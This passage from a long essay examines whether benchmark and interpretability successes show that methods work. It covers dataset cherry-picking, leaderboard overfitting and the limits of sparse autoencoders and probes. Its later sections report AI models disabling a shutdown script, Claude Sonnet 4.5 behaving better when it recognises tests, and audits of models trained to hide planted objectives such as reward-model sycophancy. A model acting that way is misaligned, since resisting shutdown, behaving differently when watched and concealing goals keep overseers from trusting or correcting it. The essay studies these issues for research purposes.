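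One of the seven hacks did carry over, perhaps because successive models share quirks, and seven cases are too few for a reliable rate. Waiting for the next model also works only for people without early access to it, which may exclude employees of the company building it. Researchers can also still choose a question on which almost any technique would succeed with almost any model.

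## What does success on a benchmark show?

Coming first on a benchmark shows the most when rivals tried the same targets and the winner had no say in choosing them. But people who invent a technique often choose the datasets they test it on.

### Datasets picked by the inventors

*The UCR Time Series Archive* includes a spoof report on a method that discards the first quarter of every series. The method beat the standard measure on all twenty datasets in the report, by up to 6.8 percentage points. But those datasets were hand-picked from an archive of 85, and the method cut the error by at least one point on only 19 of the 85. The report includes all 19, plus one where the improvement was just under a point. On one dataset it leaves out, the error rose by 23 points.

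When a paper covers only 20 of the archive's 85 datasets, readers usually can't tell how its authors chose them. They may have had a good reason, like the team that used 17 small datasets because its algorithm was slow, and said so. From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset. Some of these people tested on only a few anyway, and may have not cited the archive to avoid drawing attention to the broken promise.

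Respectable methods also benefit when researchers can choose which datasets to report. For *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Luis Roque and colleagues ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could pass as the best and 92% as among the top three. With four, 46% (six of the 13) could pass as the best, and even with six, 77% could reach the top three. One neural network, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset.

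These figures put a rough limit on how much evidence a claim to be the best provides. If the best method is among the six, five of the other twelve could make the same claim. So if every team searches for its four most favorable datasets, the best method is only 2.4 times as likely to make the claim as a method picked at random from the other twelve.

Researchers choose more than the datasets. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They ran 288 analyses, covering every combination of nine selections from its 18 datasets, two measures of accuracy, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine results across datasets. Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others ranked second at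 best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten of the 13 also came last, or tied for last, in at least one analysis.

No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who improves one choice at a time. Eight of the 13 methods still reached their best possible rank, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes. The choice of datasets and accuracy measure mattered most. Once these were fixed, the other choices usually changed the rankings much less, so a field that agrees on its datasets and measure removes most of a researcher's freedom to improve a method's rank in this way.

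In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) had already argued that a method may look superior because it suits the tasks its field happens to use. They compared more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three lists. Six winners among 55 models is a much smaller share than six among 13, partly because each model had many more rivals to beat.

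### What adoption by a field changes

When a field adopts a benchmark, inventors can no longer pick their own targets. In the first decade of research on mining time series, most papers tested their method on a single artificial dataset that the authors had made. The UCR archive, which opened in 2002, gave everyone the same data with the same split into training and test sets, so if two teams run the same deterministic method and get different scores, one of them has made a mistake.

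Adoption also changes who tunes the older methods used for comparison. Authors who compare their own method with an older one have little reason to tune the older one well. The archive's maintainers suspect that a trivial change to their standard baseline, such as smoothing the data, would have produced the same improvement as many of the hundreds of papers that beat it. On a shared benchmark, the older method's supporters can submit a well-tuned version, which the new method then has to beat.

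Failures are also harder to hide. A poor score stays in the table, and a missing score may make reviewers suspicious. As with CASP, readers can also see how other techniques did on the same targets. But some technique will always come first, even if all of them are equally good, so first place is little evidence that a technique is better unless it leads by a clear margin.

### How a field can overfit a test it shares

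The main cost of a shared benchmark is that everyone uses the same test data again and again. In machine learning, a test score is supposed to estimate how well a model will do on new examples. If researchers fix k models in advance and score them all on n examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that no score is off by more than

√(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, this is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Reuse alone therefore makes scores only slightly less reliable. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the same point, and says the danger arises when researchers see how earlier models scored before they design the next one.

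As an extreme example, suppose that a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict. A researcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees only their scores, the best of which will be about 51.6%. The researcher then reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer across all 1,000 sets for each question. Each set is now right very slightly more than half the time, and combining these slight advantages raises the score to about 60%. On new questions, the same method would be right half the time.

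The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this problem adaptive overfitting, and warns that data can never be a true test set again once information from it has reached the modeller. This can happen without cheating. A field follows a slower version of the same procedure when it keeps the changes that raised the score, combines them and tests again.

In prediction contests run by the company Kaggle, entrants can submit many models to a public leaderboard, and at the end the organisers score the best entries on new data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that the final scores frequently revealed significant overfitting to the leaderboard's test data. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that found little evidence of such overfitting.

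### A second ImageNet test

The best-known check on adaptive overfitting concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers very similar instructions for confirming the labels. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark.

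Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings largely held. The top model fell only from first to third, and AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place.

If years of tuning had merely fitted newer models to the old photographs, the newer models should have lost the most. In fact the models with the highest original scores tended to lose less. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

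new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.7 points. This tells against the simplest story, in which a decade of progress existed only on the test set.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were harder. When they built another version from the photographs that workers had most often matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original instead of 12 points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the two sets. The replication relied on the votes of a few workers per photograph, so a photograph selected for a high share of votes may have received that share by chance. After they corrected for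 this bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Adaptive overfitting could still account for some of that remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it might have contributed about equally to every model's drop in accuracy, which would leave the rankings unchanged. They suggest that it did so little harm because researchers may focus only on results that beat the record, which limits how much they learn from the test, and because the models they try may be too similar to overfit to its quirks.

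A recent experiment also found that rankings are more robust than scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and deliberately used the test data to choose settings such as the learning rate. This inflated the scores on every benchmark, but the effect was usually smaller than that of other sources of chance variation, such as how the data were split. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way, though tuning only one made the comparison unfair. But they drew each model's 30 settings at random instead of using earlier scores to choose later settings, so their experiment leaves out the feedback that makes the voting trick so powerful.

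These results concern models whose training data did not include the test examples. A language model's training data, if it covers much of the internet, may include the test questions, as has happened with some mathematics tests. Ranking models doesn't correct for this if only some of them were trained on the questions.

### Twenty-seven private tries

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead means users should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

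Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

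To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from ordinary noise. The margins in the experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. If a company's model were really 10 points worse than a rival's, it would still score higher about a quarter of the time with one entry each, and about four times in five if the company could pick the best of 27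 entries against the rival's one. Scoring the chosen version again from scratch after its release would remove this advantage.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on how wide a curve the researchers assumed. Its own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences. The 100-point figure is therefore doubtful, at least for identical copies.

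Different versions of a model also differ in quality, and picking the one users like best is ordinary product development. The operators made this defence in a statement that The Decoder reported, adding that it is good if testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences. But an improvement found this way may not extend beyond the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

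LMArena, now called Arena, says that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for. Equal access would make the comparison between companies fairer, but readers would still need the number of tries to know how far to discount a score. Under a policy updated in April 2026, a developer that wants an early score published must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This prevents a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but it doesn't show readers how many versions scored lower.

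### How benchmarks come and go

Researchers tend to use the benchmarks that others already use, so Dehghani and colleagues compare a benchmark's early success to a post going viral. An influential paper can also make a benchmark popular. A test of whether models match verbs to their subjects spread after researchers began using it to show an advantage of recurrent networks over Transformers, the design behind most current language models. The field's shared target had therefore become popular partly because it suited a particular technique.

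Convenience also affects what goes into a benchmark. The maintainers of the UCR archive admit that it leans towards their own hobbies and interests, including insects, arrowheads and stars, and towards data they could produce with a cheap scanner or camera. They accepted any dataset offered to them, but few people contributed.

What a benchmark leaves out can shape the techniques a field develops. A shop that forecasts its sales usually knows its future prices and promotions. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared their benchmark, *fev-bench*, with eight earlier general forecasting benchmarks and found that none of the eight had a task with extra information like this. Most of the large pretrained forecasting models can't use such information, which Shchur and colleagues blame on the benchmarks. In *fev-bench*, 46 of the 100 tasks include it.

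Benchmarks built for the same purpose can rank methods differently. Image classifiers sometimes rely on misleading clues, such as the water behind a water bird. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared several benchmarks that test methods for preventing this. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. On a third benchmark, ordinary training caused hardly any of the failures that the methods are meant to prevent, so a high score there is little evidence that a method prevents them. Newer benchmarks, such as those in which researchers look for behaviours hidden in a language model, raise the same question of whether a high score shows that a method works.

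Developers also choose which established benchmarks to report. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports by large AI developers from 2022 to 2025. A company can't change the contents of a benchmark that others have adopted, but if it reports on twenty of the 190, it is as free to choose as the spoof report's author was.

Many benchmarks eventually stop distinguishing the best models from one another, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar and colleagues measured it in 60 benchmarks with the index

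S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. They found that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more often so.

That proportion depends on an unusual choice. The researchers calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. A test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the top models score around 80%, the standard error of the gap is then 5.7 points instead of 0.57, and a five-point lead looks like a near tie. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated depends much less on this choice, so the link with age is more secure than the proportion. Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test data private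 made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private.

Saturation can be good news, because models may have mastered the task. It also gives developers a reason to drop the benchmark and its makers a reason to write a harder one. If the makers fill the new version with questions that current models get wrong, its scores will understate how well those models do on ordinary questions. CASP's 2026 targets will probably understate AlphaFold 3's performance in the same way.

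### What a top score supports

Researchers often call the model with the highest average score "state of the art", which suggests more than a high average. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three simple checks on such claims: whether the average lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, whether the leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

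Suppose that model A beats model B by 20 points on one task and loses by one point on each of nine others. A's average is 1.1 points higher, so it ranks above B. But A fails all three checks: the differences between the models have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, A wins on only 10% of the tasks, and removing the one task A wins puts B in front.

Oh compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards, up to twenty on each, and found that in more than half of the pairs the higher-ranked model failed at least one check. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, and they were about as common with all 57 subjects as with seven. So a higher average often doesn't show what readers think it shows. The result doesn't mean that half of published claims are wrong, because Oh compared all possible pairs of leading models, whether or not anyone had claimed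 that one was better.

Using more datasets may matter less than choosing them without regard to the results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tried to reproduce the rankings from 112 time series datasets with a much smaller set. They chose datasets using only the datasets' own features, and some of their methods deliberately picked datasets that were unlike one another. Their best method needed five datasets to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full one. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, careful selection was hardly better than picking at random.

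A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right winner. If the first and second of twenty models swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still above 0.998. To judge whether a lead is secure, Shchur and colleagues repeatedly draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate each comparison. If one model beats another in nearly all of these draws, its lead doesn't depend on a few tasks. The method can't account for kinds of task that the benchmark doesn't include.

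A lead that passes such checks is good evidence that a technique beats its rivals on tasks like those in the benchmark, as long as the rival teams had a similar chance to tune their entries and the winning team reports how many versions it tried. The score itself is a less reliable guide to performance elsewhere, as the new ImageNet test showed, and an average over many tasks can hide a technique's failure on the one a user needs. Bell and colleagues advise people to rely on the benchmark most like their own problem. A shop choosing a forecasting model could go further by holding back its last three months of sales and testing how well the top few models predict them.

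## What have successes in interpretability shown?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internals. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes layer by layer before it answers. Until recently the field had few shared benchmarks, so researchers mostly chose for themselves which behaviour to explain and how to score the explanation. They also have no full set of correct answers to check their explanations against, because nobody knows all the concepts inside a language model. Predictions in CASP can be checked because a laboratory eventually measures each protein's shape.

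Much of this work relies on three tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people can recognise. Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labelled examples, so it might find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

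### Displays and reconstruction scores

The best-known demonstration of an SAE came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models, and when they amplified it, the model began to mention the bridge even when it was irrelevant. This showed that an SAE can find at least one feature that controls behaviour in the expected way. But the researchers had picked that feature from millions, so the result did not show how many others do the same.

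For a broader measure, researchers used the quantity that SAEs learn to minimise:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features),

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the price of using another feature. One SAE was better than another if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of features. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them.

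A better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

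Researchers had also reported some practical successes, such as using SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier or to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study examined a single example in detail, and that some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did.

### Tests that simpler methods could win

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team looked for a task that had an objective score and mattered to people outside interpretability. Among such tasks, they chose detecting harmful requests because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. Some of these requests were disguised by "jailbreaks", wordings that trick a model into complying. The team expected that a probe using only a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in its training examples, and so detect unfamiliar jailbreaks better.

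They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask the model only to count the words in a dangerous request, and a test prompt might ask it to repeat the request in capitals. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

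An ordinary probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about twenty features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

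A technique's failure is stronger evidence against it when its own supporters chose the target to suit it. Smith and colleagues chose a task they expected to suit sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but an ordinary probe did so well that the SAEs could at best have tied with it. They also later doubted their original reasoning, because even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than a probe. They describe the general difficulty as "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". One success might not extend to less "cherry-picked" cases, and one failure might only mean that the task was a bad fit.

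Kantamneni and colleagues reduced that uncertainty by using 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They also made the tasks harder by removing training examples, unbalancing the classes, corrupting labels or changing the kind of text in the test. To keep the comparison fair, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, first from five standard methods and then with SAE probes added to the options. Under normal conditions, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no meaningful average gain when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and SAE probes did worse than a standard probe when labels were corrupted or the kind of text changed.

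An SAE can fail on unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature had apparently learned an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why their own result differed. The Anthropic study used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs, since SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The ordinary probes in the Anthropic study may also have been too weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole prompt instead of its last word or so, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when ordinary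 probes were given a good way to do the same. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from comparing SAE probes with weaker alternatives.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used targets that should have favoured SAEs even more. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of the SAEs' own features, so the SAEs supposedly had a feature for each concept. It tested how well various methods could detect each concept in a text and steer a model towards it. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

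| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, which is about the simplest way to find a direction, takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It beat SAEs at both tasks, and even counting words detected concepts better than the SAE features with matching labels. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so its strong results deserve some caution, but that concern doesn't apply to prompting or difference in means, which they didn't invent.

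The SAEs did poorly partly because of their feature labels, which a language model had written. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe also detected concepts well and steered badly, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better-chosen features steer much better. They matched features to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to a standard fine-tuning method on AxBench but was still behind prompting. They developed their procedure on one layer of the model and seven of the sites, and kept another layer and four other sites for testing, which guards against overfitting. But the procedure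 discards features that seem unlikely to steer well and keeps only the fifty best remaining matches. The result is therefore good evidence that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but much weaker evidence that an SAE will have such a feature for the concept a particular user needs.

SAEs did better at revealing things researchers hadn't asked about. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that flagged ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical in a well-known dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences,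 the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Ordinary probes could also expose such problems, but in both studies the researchers noticed them first with an SAE.

### Starting from the problem

In its December 2025 essay, the DeepMind team drew on its experience with SAEs to recommend choosing a proxy task before a method and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores and felt that it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It now advises researchers to begin with a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, such as catching a model that secretly works against its users. A proxy task is good if researchers can measure it on today's models and if success would make them believe they had made progress towards the goal.

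The DeepMind team gives an example of starting with simple methods. Researchers had found that models sometimes disabled a script meant to shut them down, even when explicitly asked to allow it. The team wanted to know whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this out of something like self-preservation. Before examining the model's internals, they read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to accept being shut down. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need interpretability tools in the usual sense, and a team whose goal was to demonstrate an SAE might never have tried rewording the instruction.

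The team also allows a looser approach, in which researchers follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. The team accepts a task chosen to fit the findings, but considers it a bad sign for the project if researchers make a genuine effort and can't find one.

How much such a success proves depends on how the researchers arrived at it. In one of the team's projects, researchers used an SAE and found features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They then found that they could use these features to change whether the model declined to answer questions. The team acknowledges that there are many ways to find a direction that makes a model say "I don't know", but considers this one interesting because the search that found the features made no reference to declining. The result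 was therefore use-novel, and it supports the team's account of the features better than a direction built to produce refusals would.

But the researchers were free to choose which prediction to test, and if a team tries enough of them, a mistaken finding will probably pass one. Projects that fail to find any such task are supposed to end, so readers will mostly hear about the ones that succeeded. This matters less when a team is deciding whether to spend another two weeks on an idea, because that decision doesn't need strong evidence. To claim that the method works in general, the researchers should state a further prediction before testing it, preferably on another model.

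### A test that the model recognised

The essay's main example began with a problem in a real audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and found that the measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to the model's awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

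Anthropic needed to know before the release whether it could trust its tests. Lindsey's team didn't choose this problem to suit steering, so the case is about as good as a single case can be as evidence that steering helped with a problem someone had. SAEs had no advantage here, although many researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for this kind of abstract concept.

It is less clear that the 8% is right. Nobody knew how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it really believed it was in use, so Anthropic couldn't check the number the way a crystallographer can check a predicted protein structure. The DeepMind essay mentions that the direction might also represent some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.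 The team also picked this case because it was an unusually clear illustration, so it tells us little about how often interpretability helps in audits.

### Searching for planted behaviours

In hidden-objective audits, or auditing games, one team trains an objective into a model and another has to find it, so researchers have an answer key. The DeepMind essay gives these audits as an example of a proxy task that measures understanding itself. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which the model's hidden objective was to give answers that its grading system would score highly, even where that system was wrong. Three of four teams found the objective, and SAEs were among the tools they used.

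This success was partly due to the set-up. The DeepMind team notes that players had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An ordinary search by meaning, without access to the model's internals, also did well. The game also had only one target, and players couldn't play it again once they knew the answer.

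In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as flattering every user, and others were subtle, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. This made 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

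The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model and tool. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the target model. They used another AI model to write many varied inputs, such as fragments of text for the target to continue.

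Tools that used the model's internals helped in only some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, and they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models with the tougher training. SAEs brought little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues think that noisy tools can distract the investigator from questions it would otherwise have asked.

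One of the study's case studies could give a very different impression. The model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, in eight with an SAE, and in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. If only the chat and SAE results were published, SAEs would look very successful. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so this was not a fully independent test.

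All 12 of those development models had received the milder training against confession. Some of the drop in performance on the tougher models may therefore have occurred because the tools were tuned on easier ones.

### Planted quirks and natural ones

A planted behaviour is useful as a target only if it resembles one that might arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability tools.

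How well a tool worked depended greatly on the training method, even though the quirk and its strength were nearly the same. The ranking of the training methods also varied by quirk, tool and underlying model. In most tests, the version that Szablewski and colleagues consider most realistic was among the hardest to interpret. They had worked the quirk into the data for a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding it to a finished model.

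The researchers also trained new models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. This may be because specially written training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces inside the model, while imitators learn from more ordinary-looking answers.

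A developer who knew this could make a tool look good or bad by choosing how to plant the behaviour. Others can do so by accident, since most use the standard methods to plant behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues tested only harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the effect may be larger or smaller in large models with dangerous quirks.

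Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviours that models already had, rather than planting them. Their system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picked out unexpected answers. An AI investigator then edited each prompt to find out what had caused the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes.

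Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: SAEs, activation oracles, and a newer tool that describes each activation in free text. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, with and without access to each tool. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when another AI model spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

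Karvonen and colleagues helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to choose a test the tools would fail. They think planted quirks are easier for the tools because such quirks show up as something out of place. For example, a model's secret word may appear in its activations even though it is nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. The free-text tool stated that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

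The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far that success in an auditing game may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, but it has limits. It kept only behaviours with a clear cause that editing the prompt could reveal, and a good reader may be able to guess many such causes without help. Dropping most of these filters didn't change the result. But auditors most need interpretability when editing the prompt can't settle what caused a behaviour, for example when they suspect that a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. The study also excluded steering, because changing the model's internals would be close to running the experiment whose result the tool was supposed to predict.

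Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim too, using four published cases in which the free-text tool had produced a possible explanation for a model's odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. In at least 60% of attempts, the tool's explanation was among the first three. The tool may have been right in all four cases, but they don't show that researchers needed it to come up with the explanations.

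### The case for exploring first

Critics of the problem-first approach worry that it rules out the most valuable research. Richard Ngo, who researches the theory of intelligent agents, replied to the DeepMind essay that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have justified the greatest of them in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before doing their work, how it would change the world. Another commenter answered that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team accepts that Ngo may be right and wants some of the field to keep doing basic science, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer basic science.

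Ngo's argument is about which projects to start. It doesn't make a demonstration more convincing when the project's own members chose it. Newton couldn't have foreseen the uses of his mechanics, but other people could later test it on planets and tides that he hadn't selected to make it look good. Ngo's argument does show that an early failure on a proxy task may be only weak evidence against a young idea. For example, researchers might have abandoned SAEs before anyone noticed that they were good at exposing faults in datasets.

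Lindsey's way of working is harder to reconcile with the problem-first view, because his team produced the essay's main example. According to the essay, the team typically picks an interesting behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has been unusually successful at this kind of work and that most researchers shouldn't expect the same. That may be right, but it is hard to judge from one small group's successes, since teams that explored for months and found nothing rarely write about it. The evaluation-awareness case supports a narrower lesson, that free exploration can be a good way to solve a problem once an audit has supplied it.

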